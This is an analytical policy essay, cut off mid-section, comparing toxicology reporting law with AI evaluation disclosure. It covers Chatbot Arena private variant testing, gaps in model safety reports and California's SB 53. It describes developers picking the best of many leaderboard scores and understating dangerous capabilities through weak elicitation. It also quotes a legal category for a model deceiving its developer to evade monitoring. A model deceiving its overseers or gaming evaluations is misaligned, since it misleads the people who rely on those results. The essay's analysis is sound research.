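Lawyers still treat the point as open. Berger and Estreicher (2026), in *Revamping TSCA Section 8(e)*, list "foreign" data and jurisdiction among the issues to raise as EPA rewrites its guidance. The current version, issued in 2003 and corrected in 2005, supersedes the earlier texts, according to EPA's *Guidance Documents* page. EPA planned to publish a draft of the new guidance in 2026. It has also promised to consider results from newer methods that don't use animals, according to its *Response to Comment for TSCA Section 8(e)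 Information Collection Request (ICR) Renewal*. AI evaluation methods change much faster than those in toxicology, so a rule that listed particular kinds of test would soon be out of date.

### The amnesty of 1991

In the late 1980s EPA took action against a company for not reporting a study in which a chemical gave rodents benign tumors. Berger and Estreicher recall that the case sent "shock waves through industry". Many companies had similar studies in their files. Some had weighed each worrying result against everything else they knew about the chemical and decided that it didn't indicate a substantial risk. EPA considered this wrong because the law requires companies to give early warnings, not final judgments. Companies replied that EPA had changed its interpretation of the law, which EPA denied.

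Companies also complained that the penalties discouraged them from searching their old files. The act then allowed fines of up to $25,000 a day for each violation, so a company could in theory owe $9.1 million for a single study that was one year late, and a search might turn up dozens of late studies.

EPA responded with a one-time offer, set out in its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991). Under the original terms, a company had to sign up by May 2, 1991, search its files, and send in everything reportable by October 29. It would pay $15,000 for each study involving effects in people and $6,000 for any other study, up to $1 million in total. In return, EPA would waive all other penalties for reporting those studies late. A senior company official had to certify that the final report was true and complete. If EPA later found a reportable study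 the company had held back, the ordinary penalties applied.

At first, companies also had to agree that each study they submitted counted as a violation of the law. EPA soon dropped this condition and let them pay without admitting or denying a violation. The change probably mattered a good deal, since an admission could have helped anyone who sued them.

The amnesty program brought in thousands of studies, usually estimated at more than 10,000. EPA now receives about 500 notices a year under section 8(e), so 10,000 would be about 20 years' worth at the current rate. Berger and Estreicher caution that the exact number of section 8(e) submissions is hard to establish.

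At $6,000 each, fines for 10,000 animal studies would have totaled $60 million, though the $1 million cap must have reduced the amount for the largest companies. A company reached the cap with its 167th animal study and paid nothing for any after that. Large companies therefore had good reason to send in anything doubtful, especially as EPA could still punish them for whatever they left out. Many of the 10,000 studies were probably borderline, and the total overstates how many serious hazards companies had been hiding. The total is still strong evidence that a duty to report, with no list of studies and little enforcement, left a great deal unreported in its first 14 years.

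An amnesty removes only the fine, and a company may fear other consequences of disclosure more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 5% chance of being caught with an unreported study and would then pay a $5 million fine. If disclosing the study would lead to $100,000 of extra regulatory costs, the company does better to accept the amnesty, which costs it $106,000, than to stay silent, which costs $255,000 on average. But if disclosure would bring lawsuits worth $200 million, coming forward costs $200 million and staying silent costs about $10 million on average. The company would then disclose a study with mild findings but withhold a dangerous one, despite the amnesty.

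### What DuPont did not report

DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981 the company found PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers and in the umbilical cord blood of at least one baby, which meant it could cross the placenta. By the mid-1980s DuPont also knew that PFOA had reached public drinking water near the plant. EPA alleged in 2004 that DuPont should have reported both findings under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act.

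DuPont did not report the blood results to EPA during the amnesty, although doing so would have cost it no more than $15,000 at the program's rates. EPA learned of them in 2001 from Rob Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained company files while representing a farmer whose cattle were dying near a DuPont landfill.

DuPont maintained that it had complied with the law and that PFOA did not harm people. In December 2005 it settled without admitting liability and agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA called this the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained, but DuPont's annual sales were above $25 billion. A panel of scientists appointed under a separate settlement with local residents later found a probable link between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

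The company's thinking in 1991 isn't public. The blood results may have stayed in the files because managers feared lawsuits, because they honestly thought the results weren't reportable, or because nobody looked. The law allowed for the second explanation, since section 8(e) leaves the company to judge whether a finding points to a substantial risk. A drug company, by contrast, can't argue that a registered trial was too unimportant to report.

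### Would the chemical rule have exposed INBIFO?

If TSCA had covered cigarettes, Philip Morris's arrangement would have given it little legal protection. Osdene could certainly understand the significance of Rylander's letter of January 1982, so the company would have obtained the information when he read it and would have had 15 working days to report it. Routing the result through a Swedish professor and a Swiss subsidiary, or burning the letter, would not have removed that duty. The duty would also have covered the results that staff passed on by word of mouth.

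A duty to report what a company knows makes it illegal to hide a study, but EPA would still have had to find out that the study existed. Protecting employees who report helps only if enough of them know about the study, and at Philip Morris very few did. DuPont kept its results hidden without using a foreign laboratory.

In both cases, opposing lawyers eventually forced the company to hand over its files. Lawsuits can uncover documents that a company would never volunteer, but only if someone suffers harm, suspects the cause and has the money to sue. Lawsuits are also slow. The 1982 sidestream results stayed out of public view for about 16 years, and EPA learned of DuPont's 1981 blood tests after 20 years. An AI developer may replace a model within a year, so a lawsuit that took this long would reveal the model's behavior too late for anyone to act on it.

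An amnesty can work much faster, since EPA originally gave companies less than nine months from announcement to final submission. But it needs a credible threat of punishment. Companies came forward in 1991 after EPA had shown that it would punish a missing study, and EPA promised to pursue those that stayed out. The FDA has never fined anyone for missing trial results, so its amnesty would offer companies less. EPA has since made leniency permanent through a 1995 policy. According to Berger and Estreicher, the policy can cancel up to all of the part of a fine based on a violation's seriousness if the company audits itself and discloses what it finds. A standing offer lets a company come forward whenever it discovers a problem, but it lacks the deadline that made companies search their files in 1991.

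## Private testing of model variants on Chatbot Arena

AI developers can keep test results private even when members of the public do the testing. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI models, developers try out unreleased models under code names. Only the developer and the site's operators learn how each one scored. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that this lets large companies test many variants of a model and publish only the best score. The site began in 2023 as a university research project. Its operators were called LMArena when the paper came out and are now called Arena.

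### How votes become a ranking

A visitor types a question and gets answers from two models labeled A and B. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only after voting.

The site converts these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of rating players from the results of their matches. It assumes that the gap between two models' scores determines how often each one wins:

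chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its matches, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%. The site calculates the scores that best fit all the votes, so it can compare two models that have never been matched against each other, as long as they are linked through other opponents.

Every score contains some luck, because a different group of visitors would have voted differently. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance error. Singh and colleagues put it at about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. Removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change which model came first, according to a finding cited by Messing (2026) in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*.

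### Finding the private variants

Several of the study's researchers work at Cohere, an AI developer whose models compete on the site. Cohere therefore has a commercial interest in the matter, though the team also included researchers from Princeton, Stanford and other institutions. In November 2024, the Cohere researchers asked the site's operators why one of the company's models appeared in so few matches, and learned during these talks that some companies were privately testing several variants.

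The researchers gathered records of about two million matches, and their audit covered 243 public models from 42 developers. These records couldn't show private testing, because the operators remove private models' matches before sharing data. So from January to March 2025 the researchers ran a script that entered about 150 matches a day, 5,864 in all, and asked the models "Who are you?" The site discards votes from matches in which a model reveals its identity, so the script didn't distort the ranking.

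A model code-named "kronus", for example, identified itself 73 times with answers such as "Llama, trained by Meta." The team attributed 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon, and found none from academic laboratories. Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that can interpret images.

Models' answers about who built them are unreliable. Some of LMArena's own experimental models gave their name as ChatGPT, and two of Nvidia's gave theirs as Llama Nemotron because Nvidia had built them on Meta's Llama. Seven of the 27 attributions to Meta rest on four answers or fewer, so a few could be wrong. But the team also found 14 private models it couldn't identify, which could include others from Meta, and LMArena didn't dispute the figure of 27 in its published reply.

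The team couldn't see how the private models scored, so there is no direct evidence of how much Meta gained by testing so many. The team instead estimated the possible gain using arithmetic, simulations and a small experiment.

### The best of 27

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants and collects about 1,200 votes on each, which gives each score a standard error of 10 points. Some variants will score too high by luck and others too low. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest score will on average be 2.0 standard errors above the true value, so a developer that publishes only that score will overstate the model's quality by about 20 points. A drug company that picks the best of 20 outcomes after seeing the data benefits from luck in the same way.

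| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess with 1,200 votes each | Expected excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 12 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 14 points |

The first few variants add most of the bias, so a limit of ten would still allow three-quarters of the bias that 27 produce. Singh and colleagues approximate the bias from *N* variants as the square root of 2 ln *N* standard errors. This overstates it, giving 2.6 standard errors for 27 variants instead of 2.0.

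"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a trial of the strategy on the real site. The researchers submitted two copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operators that they were identical. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable, but a developer could still have published the higher score and gained four places. Two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

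In practice a developer's variants differ, so part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the chance error is still 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4 points, and the best of 27 will score about 45 points above the average variant. On average 20² ÷ (20² + 10²), or 80%, of that lead is real. The winner is therefore about 36 points better than the average variant, and its published score is only about 9 points too high.

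The study's formula for variants that differ counts the whole lead as bias, which is a mistake if the question is how good the published model is. The study's point about fairness doesn't depend on that formula. In one of the study's simulations, a developer whose models are weaker on average overtakes a stronger rival by testing many models and publishing the best, while the rival submits only one. Visitors may really prefer the published model, but its rank is weak evidence of which company builds better models overall.

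Scoring the winner again using only fresh votes removes the bias, because the luck that made it win doesn't carry over. If the site adds the fresh votes to the old ones, the remaining bias is proportional to the old votes' share of the total, so adding 1,200 votes to the original 1,200 would cut a 20-point excess to 10.

Benchmarks with fixed questions usually can't collect new votes, but the bias there tends to be smaller because similar variants get many of the same questions wrong. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated that 27 variants could require the same correction as five to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. They also found that, of 394 gaps between neighboring models on another leaderboard, only three were large enough to rule out chance, even before correcting for hidden variants.

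### Meta ranked one model and released another

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1,417 on Chatbot Arena, enough for second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download. The wording was easy to miss. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison first reported that Maverick was in second place, then added a correction that the ranked model was a different one.

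LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's matches. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), its answers in these matches were longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The experimental version dropped to fifth place under a setting that adjusts for style. When LMArena tested the version Meta released, it ranked 32nd. Many models had similar scores, so 30 places needn't mean a large difference in quality, but readers of Meta's announcement would have expected a model near the top.

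LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the site didn't specifically forbid customized versions, and that Meta had labeled its entry "experimental". Meta replied that it experiments with many versions, and its head of generative AI denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist, said in a *Financial Times* interview quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

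The site needed a rule that the ranked model be the same as the released one, because more votes on the experimental version would only have measured the wrong model more precisely.

### Who receives the visitors' questions

Private testing also gives developers data. Each match sends a visitor's question to two models, and a developer that runs its own model can keep the questions sent to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of this data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 30%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in 34% of the matches the team sampled, compared with at most about 3% for models from the nonprofit Allen AI. Testing more variants brings in more questions, and Cohere's share rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one variant to three.

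The questions are useful because some of them recur. About 7% of those that Cohere's models received in December 2024 came up again in January, word for word. To measure the benefit, the team trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of data from the site, then tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions taken from Chatbot Arena. An AI model judged their answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. The version trained without the site's data won 23.5% of the comparisons, while the version whose training mix was 70% site data won 49.9%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly, so the training seems to have taught the model to answer this site's questions rather than improving it overall.

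LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters. The objection is fair about the size of the gain, because the experiment shows that the data help with similar questions but not how many points they would add on the real leaderboard.

### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several other claims, including the suggestion in an early version of the study that private testing could raise a score by more than 100 points. LMArena replied that this figure came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. It estimates that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points, and that this gain fades as new votes arrive. The main text of the study's later version gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants that truly differ. Estimates of the gain from luck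 alone are much closer, at 11 points from LMArena, 14 in the table above and 18 by the study's formula.

LMArena also denied favoring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Cohere's researchers say the company had never tested a private variant before they began their experiments, so those nine tests don't show that smaller developers had known about the option. LMArena also pointed out that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. But in the same reply it promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests the earlier policy had not made this clear.

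Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants each developer could test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena had all the scores, so it could have published them without the developers' help. Instead, it offered to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to keep that label until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

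### The rules in 2026

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several model variants privately. Arena gives each variant an anonymous label, collects at least 1,000 votes unless the developer withdraws it sooner, shares the result with the developer and removes the variant from the site. Arena also gives the developer data from the conversations. But nobody can stop a test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score.

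If a developer releases a model that it tested privately, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model has "enough" fresh votes. This is broader than the original offer because it applies however many variants the developer tested, but the policy doesn't specify how many votes are enough or whether the old ones still count.

Arena has also acted on the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a score listed at launch, before the model is generally available, must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks. If Arena finds that they differ, it removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the released version.

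These rules make the published score more accurate without revealing the unpublished ones. Arena earns its money by selling evaluations to customers that include AI developers, according to its *FAQ*, so it may be reluctant to go further.

### When the high score is the one to hide

Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, not whether a model is safe. The 27 variants are evidence that developers will test privately on a large scale when the rules allow it, but not that they pick among safety results. Developers gain by hiding low scores on Chatbot Arena, whereas they would gain by hiding high scores on a test of dangerous abilities. A developer that tested 27 equally dangerous checkpoints and reported only the lowest score would understate the danger by about two standard errors.

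Retesting helps less with dangerous abilities. Arena can collect new votes after the public starts using a model, but outsiders can't retest a model that stays in internal use. Even after a release, a model's safeguards can keep outsiders from seeing what it could do without those safeguards. A developer can also get a low score on a test of dangerous abilities by making little effort to bring them out, which would be self-defeating on Chatbot Arena, where developers want high scores.

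It also matters less on Chatbot Arena if a duty to publish results discourages testing, because fewer private variants would do little harm and would leave more matches for everyone else's models.

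## Missing, late and partial safety reports on released models, 2025 to 2026

Released models are publicly known, unlike private variants on Chatbot Arena, which can disappear without the public ever learning their names. Anyone can therefore list the models a company has released and look for published safety results for each one. Because this list records releases and not tests, it can show that a model has no published result, but not whether the developer is withholding one.

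### A count of 857 Chinese releases

SemiAnalysis, a California technology research firm, reviewed the models released by nine leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. These companies released 857 models between 2021 and September 15, 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report on the review. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 of them (3.6%). Only nine (1.1%) had such a result at or before launch.

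Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, explains that a result counted only if it concerned harmful answers, ways around the model's restrictions, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, and applied to a particular version of the model. A general assurance that the company takes safety seriously would not count. For 16 models, the results came after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349.

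| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Matched result after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Matched result, timing not given | 6 | 0.7% |
| No published safety result | 813 | 94.9% |
| Remainder | 13 | 1.5% |

The last row is the total minus the other figures. These 13 releases probably came with some safety information but no result for the exact version released.

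The nine launch documents were also narrow in scope. Four described how safely the model behaves, and only three covered its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. So about one release in 286 came with published results on the dangers that worry governments most. Z.ai's document for GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of these dangers.

The 3.6% figure needs careful interpretation because it covers 857 releases, about 95 per company in less than six years. The list must include many small models and minor variants, and few people would expect a separate bioweapons test for each of those. It also starts in 2021, when safety reports were rare everywhere, so a figure for 2026 alone would better reflect current practice. But the gap extends beyond minor models. SemiAnalysis found no published results for 93% of the reasoning models, which work through a problem step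 by step before answering and are improving faster than the rest.

The missing results also don't show that anyone broke a rule. As Antipov notes, Chinese regulation mainly covers applications, content and the behavior of AI agents, and doesn't yet require developers of the most advanced models to test them for dangerous capabilities.

Developers may have run tests that they didn't publish, and the count can't show how many. SemiAnalysis would have found the same 3.6% whether developers tested only 31 of the 857 models and published all the results, or tested all 857 and withheld the results for 826. A duty to publish would fix the failure to disclose in the second case, but not the failure to test in the first.

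SemiAnalysis didn't apply the same count to American developers, so the 3.6% can't show that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones. The nearest comparison is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). Of the seven companies it graded, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. But this finding covers companies, not individual releases, and a company can publish a thorough report on one model and nothing on the next.

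### Three of the most detailed reports

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports from the same three companies with STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025 and among the most detailed of the time. Other companies had published nothing on their main models, or too little to compare.

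For most of the benchmarks, two of the three analysts worked through the checklist separately, then all three settled disagreements and sent their judgments to the companies for comment. The analysts had helped write STREAM, the standard they were applying. The reports came out before STREAM did, so a low score doesn't mean that a company broke a commitment to follow it.

STREAM has 28 items, but some are alternatives, such as separate questions for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one benchmark. At least one of the three reports fully met eight items. Another eight were only partly met by any report, and all three reports missed the remaining seven. Scores for individual benchmarks were lower than this combined score. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable items for its version of ProtocolQA, but only eight of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological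 risk. Anthropic's best score on a benchmark was 11 of 23, and Google's was five of 19.

None of the reports gave an example benchmark question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Elicitation is how testers bring out a model's abilities, through the wording of prompts, the tools they provide and the computing time they allow. Without a description of it, readers can't tell whether a model scored low because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't do enough to bring it out. And if a developer doesn't say which results would have counted as alarming, it can interpret almost any result as reassuring.

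OpenAI and Anthropic had partly addressed this last item. OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, but not how the results would combine into an overall judgment. Reed and colleagues would like developers to say publicly in advance what evidence would be worrying. This would be a mild form of preregistration, since developers would not be bound by what they said and could change a plan that turned out to be wrong.

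The o3 report shows how much the choice of measure can matter. The Virology Capabilities Test asks a model to find what has gone wrong in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1. SecureBio, which built the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to pick out every correct answer. On that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The easier version may have been too easy to show a difference between the two models, so a reader of OpenAI's report would have missed a real improvement in a worrying skill.

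OpenAI stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so this wasn't outcome switching. But OpenAI didn't warn in the report that the format could hide a difference, although it gave a clear explanation of this sort for its changes to ProtocolQA.

Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not with those of human experts. This showed that the new model was better than its predecessors, but not whether it was good enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model beat them on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. Gemini took an easier version of the virology test than the experts did, so that comparison favors the model. Even so, most readers would react quite differently to expert-level scores than to a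 modest gain over the last Gemini.

For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported on 33 private questions about biological weapons and the steps in making them. It published no sample question, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a complicated process. Publishing a single question with the pathogen's name removed would have helped a good deal.

Many of these gaps could have innocent explanations. Publishing details of elicitation could help attackers or competitors, and McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers write model reports on aggressive commercial schedules. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had given some testers a few days for work that used to take weeks or months. Haste would explain a thin account of methods about as well as concealment would. It is a weaker explanation for omitting expert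 scores that a developer could have copied from the papers that introduced the benchmarks.

Developers can also select which of outside testers' findings appear in their safety reports. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI has the final say on what goes into its system cards, including excerpts from outside testers' reports.

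Three reports from one spring are a small sample, and each model now has successors. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. But STREAM scores cover only the benchmarks that a report includes, so a developer could raise its average by leaving out the benchmark it had documented worst.

### A survey of 100,000 published results

By contrast, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) has very broad coverage but little depth. It combines public leaderboards, output from testing software and contributions from other researchers into one database of 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks test general abilities such as mathematics and programming, not dangerous ones.

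For each result, the team checked whether the record contained the basic settings needed to rerun the test. These include the maximum length of the model's answers and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. If the model worked as an agent, taking many steps on its own, the record also had to describe the test plan and the limits on the agent.

At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. The maximum length was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%. For tests of agents, the plan and the limits were missing every time. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

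Test settings, such as a limit on output length, can change the result. A model that has to stop after 1,000 words may fail a problem it would have solved in 5,000, and readers who see only the score will think the model can't solve it. In a test for a dangerous capability, that mistake makes the model look safer than it is.

The survey also scored how well each benchmark was documented, using 28 items such as its purpose and known limitations. The median was 10.7%, or three items out of 28. This probably understates how well the benchmarks are documented. Much of the documentation comes from a separate collection that covers only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark very likely had no such record in the database, even if its creators published documentation elsewhere. Similarly, developers could have reported some of the missing settings in long PDFs that never reached the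 database.

No benchmark's record linked to a preregistered plan. That fits the general impression that AI developers rarely preregister evaluations, but the item for plans may have been empty partly because nobody had looked for any. The only other item that was empty in every record relies on people volunteering the information.

Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organizations reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences must be due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for, and others come from different settings. A reader with only one score would not know that another team might get a noticeably different one.

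Developers were the only source for just 0.8% of safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% of tests of agents. But the safety benchmarks are mostly tests that outsiders can run. A bioweapons test that a developer built itself, like Anthropic's 33 questions, isn't available for others to repeat.

The database is also built from published results, so it can show when a score lacks details such as the temperature setting, but it cannot detect scores that were never published. If a developer tested 27 variants and published one result, the survey would record only that result.

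### "Experimental", "not a frontier model" and "Pro"

Some of the best-known disputes concern models from companies that do publish detailed reports. In these cases, the developer's reason for not publishing one at launch depended on how it labeled the model.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model report, explaining that the release was "experimental". It said it had already tested the model for safety and would publish a report when the model became generally available. Instead, it published a short report about three weeks after the release, while the model was still officially a preview. The version of the report that Reed and colleagues graded came out on June 27, three months after people had started using the model.

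Google's position has some merit. A developer may change an experimental model several times in response to feedback, and a report on the first version would soon be out of date. But a person who wants help with a dangerous task can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one. Since Google said it had done the tests, it could have published what it had and updated the report later. The experimental label also has no natural time limit, so a developer that has to report only at general availability can delay the report by delaying the announcement.

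Google had said that it had results, so by the logic of unravelling, outsiders should have suspected that they were bad. But hardly anyone could conclude this with much confidence, because Google had promised a report and a delay of a few weeks is just as consistent with slow paperwork. A promise to publish later makes silence weaker evidence of bad results, as long as people believe the promise.

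OpenAI went further with GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. It said the model would not get its own system card because it was not a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). EA Crux Project lists GPT-4.1 as having no technical safety report.

The best argument for this exemption is that OpenAI released o3, a stronger reasoning model, in the same week and published a report on it. If o3 can't give a would-be terrorist much help, a weaker model from the same company probably can't either. Many of the 813 Chinese releases without results could qualify for the same exemption if their developers had published results for their strongest models.

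This reasoning works for capabilities but not for safeguards. A weaker model may refuse fewer dangerous requests than a stronger one, which could make it more useful to someone with bad intentions. "Weaker" also depends on the task, since one model can be worse at mathematics and better at following long instructions. This approach also lets the developer decide whether its own model counts as frontier, usually based on tests that outsiders haven't seen. No US law required a report on GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro at the time; California's law on frontier models took effect only in 2026.

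In March 2026 critics complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro without its own system card. OpenAI has generally used "Pro" for versions that spend more computing power on each answer. If two versions share the same underlying model, one document can reasonably cover both, since a second full report would repeat much of the first. Whether it does depends on which version the testers ran.

Extra computing power can greatly raise a model's score in a test of dangerous capabilities. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a difficult laboratory problem on any one attempt, then with eight independent attempts and the ability to recognize a correct solution, its chance of success is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. The real gain would be smaller, because attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes and models don't always recognize the right answer. But if the developer would start to worry at 50%, a gain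 of 20 percentage points would be enough to reach that level, and a report based on single attempts would still show 30%.

To cover a Pro version, a shared system card would need to state that testers ran that version with as much computing power as customers can use, or explain why the standard version's results still apply.

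## California's frontier AI law and the tests it does not reach

Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety report on each powerful model they release. It was the first US state law written specifically for the most capable models. Developers must publish the report when outsiders get access to the model, so they can't delay it by calling the release experimental. But the public learns much less about tests on models that stay inside the company.

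### Who must publish, and when

Whether SB 53 applies depends on computing power and revenue. The text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained one, or begun to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

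A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. Developers choose their own tests and decide which results count as alarming.

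The law requires developers to report by the time they deploy a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, copying or modification. By then, a large developer must have published a transparency report that summarizes the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card with this information is enough. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

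These rules would have settled some of the disputes of 2025. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the computing threshold, Google would have had to publish its results with the experimental release, not three weeks later. OpenAI could have exempted GPT-4.1 only if the computing power used to train it fell below the threshold, regardless of how capable the company thought it was. GPT-5.4 Pro is a harder case because a developer must publish a new report for a "substantially modified version" of an existing model, and each developer explains in its own framework how it decides what counts as one.

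The framework also works as a weak registry, because readers who know what a developer has promised to assess can notice when a result is missing. That gives developers a reason to promise little, since a vague framework is hard to violate.

A developer that tests a model again after release and finds something worse doesn't have to publish a new report unless it substantially modifies the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, cites the tobacco industry's concealment of its research as a reason for requiring these reports. But Philip Morris ran its smoke experiments in Cologne on a kind of product already on sale. A developer that made a comparable discovery about a released model could stay silent, though SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are made reasonably and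 in good faith.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

### What the state hears in confidence

The state's Office of Emergency Services receives two kinds of confidential report. In the first, large developers must summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They must send this summary every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose and give the Office in writing.

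All frontier developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. An event counts as a critical safety incident in four situations:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this leads to death or injury.
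- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model uses deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior.

California's public records law doesn't apply to the incident reports or the internal-use summaries. From 2027 the Office will give the legislature and the governor anonymized, combined information on incidents each year, but SB 53 doesn't provide for a similar report on the summaries. The public may therefore never learn how many summaries developers have sent.

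Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report the company to the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe it is breaking SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The developer may not punish them or use a contract to silence them. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on the company's response. Unlike the federal chemical law, SB 53 does not require employees to report what they know.

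A large developer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The smallest companies that count as large have $500 million in annual revenue, so they take in $1 million about every 18 hours. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they don't appear in the penalty section.

### What legislators removed

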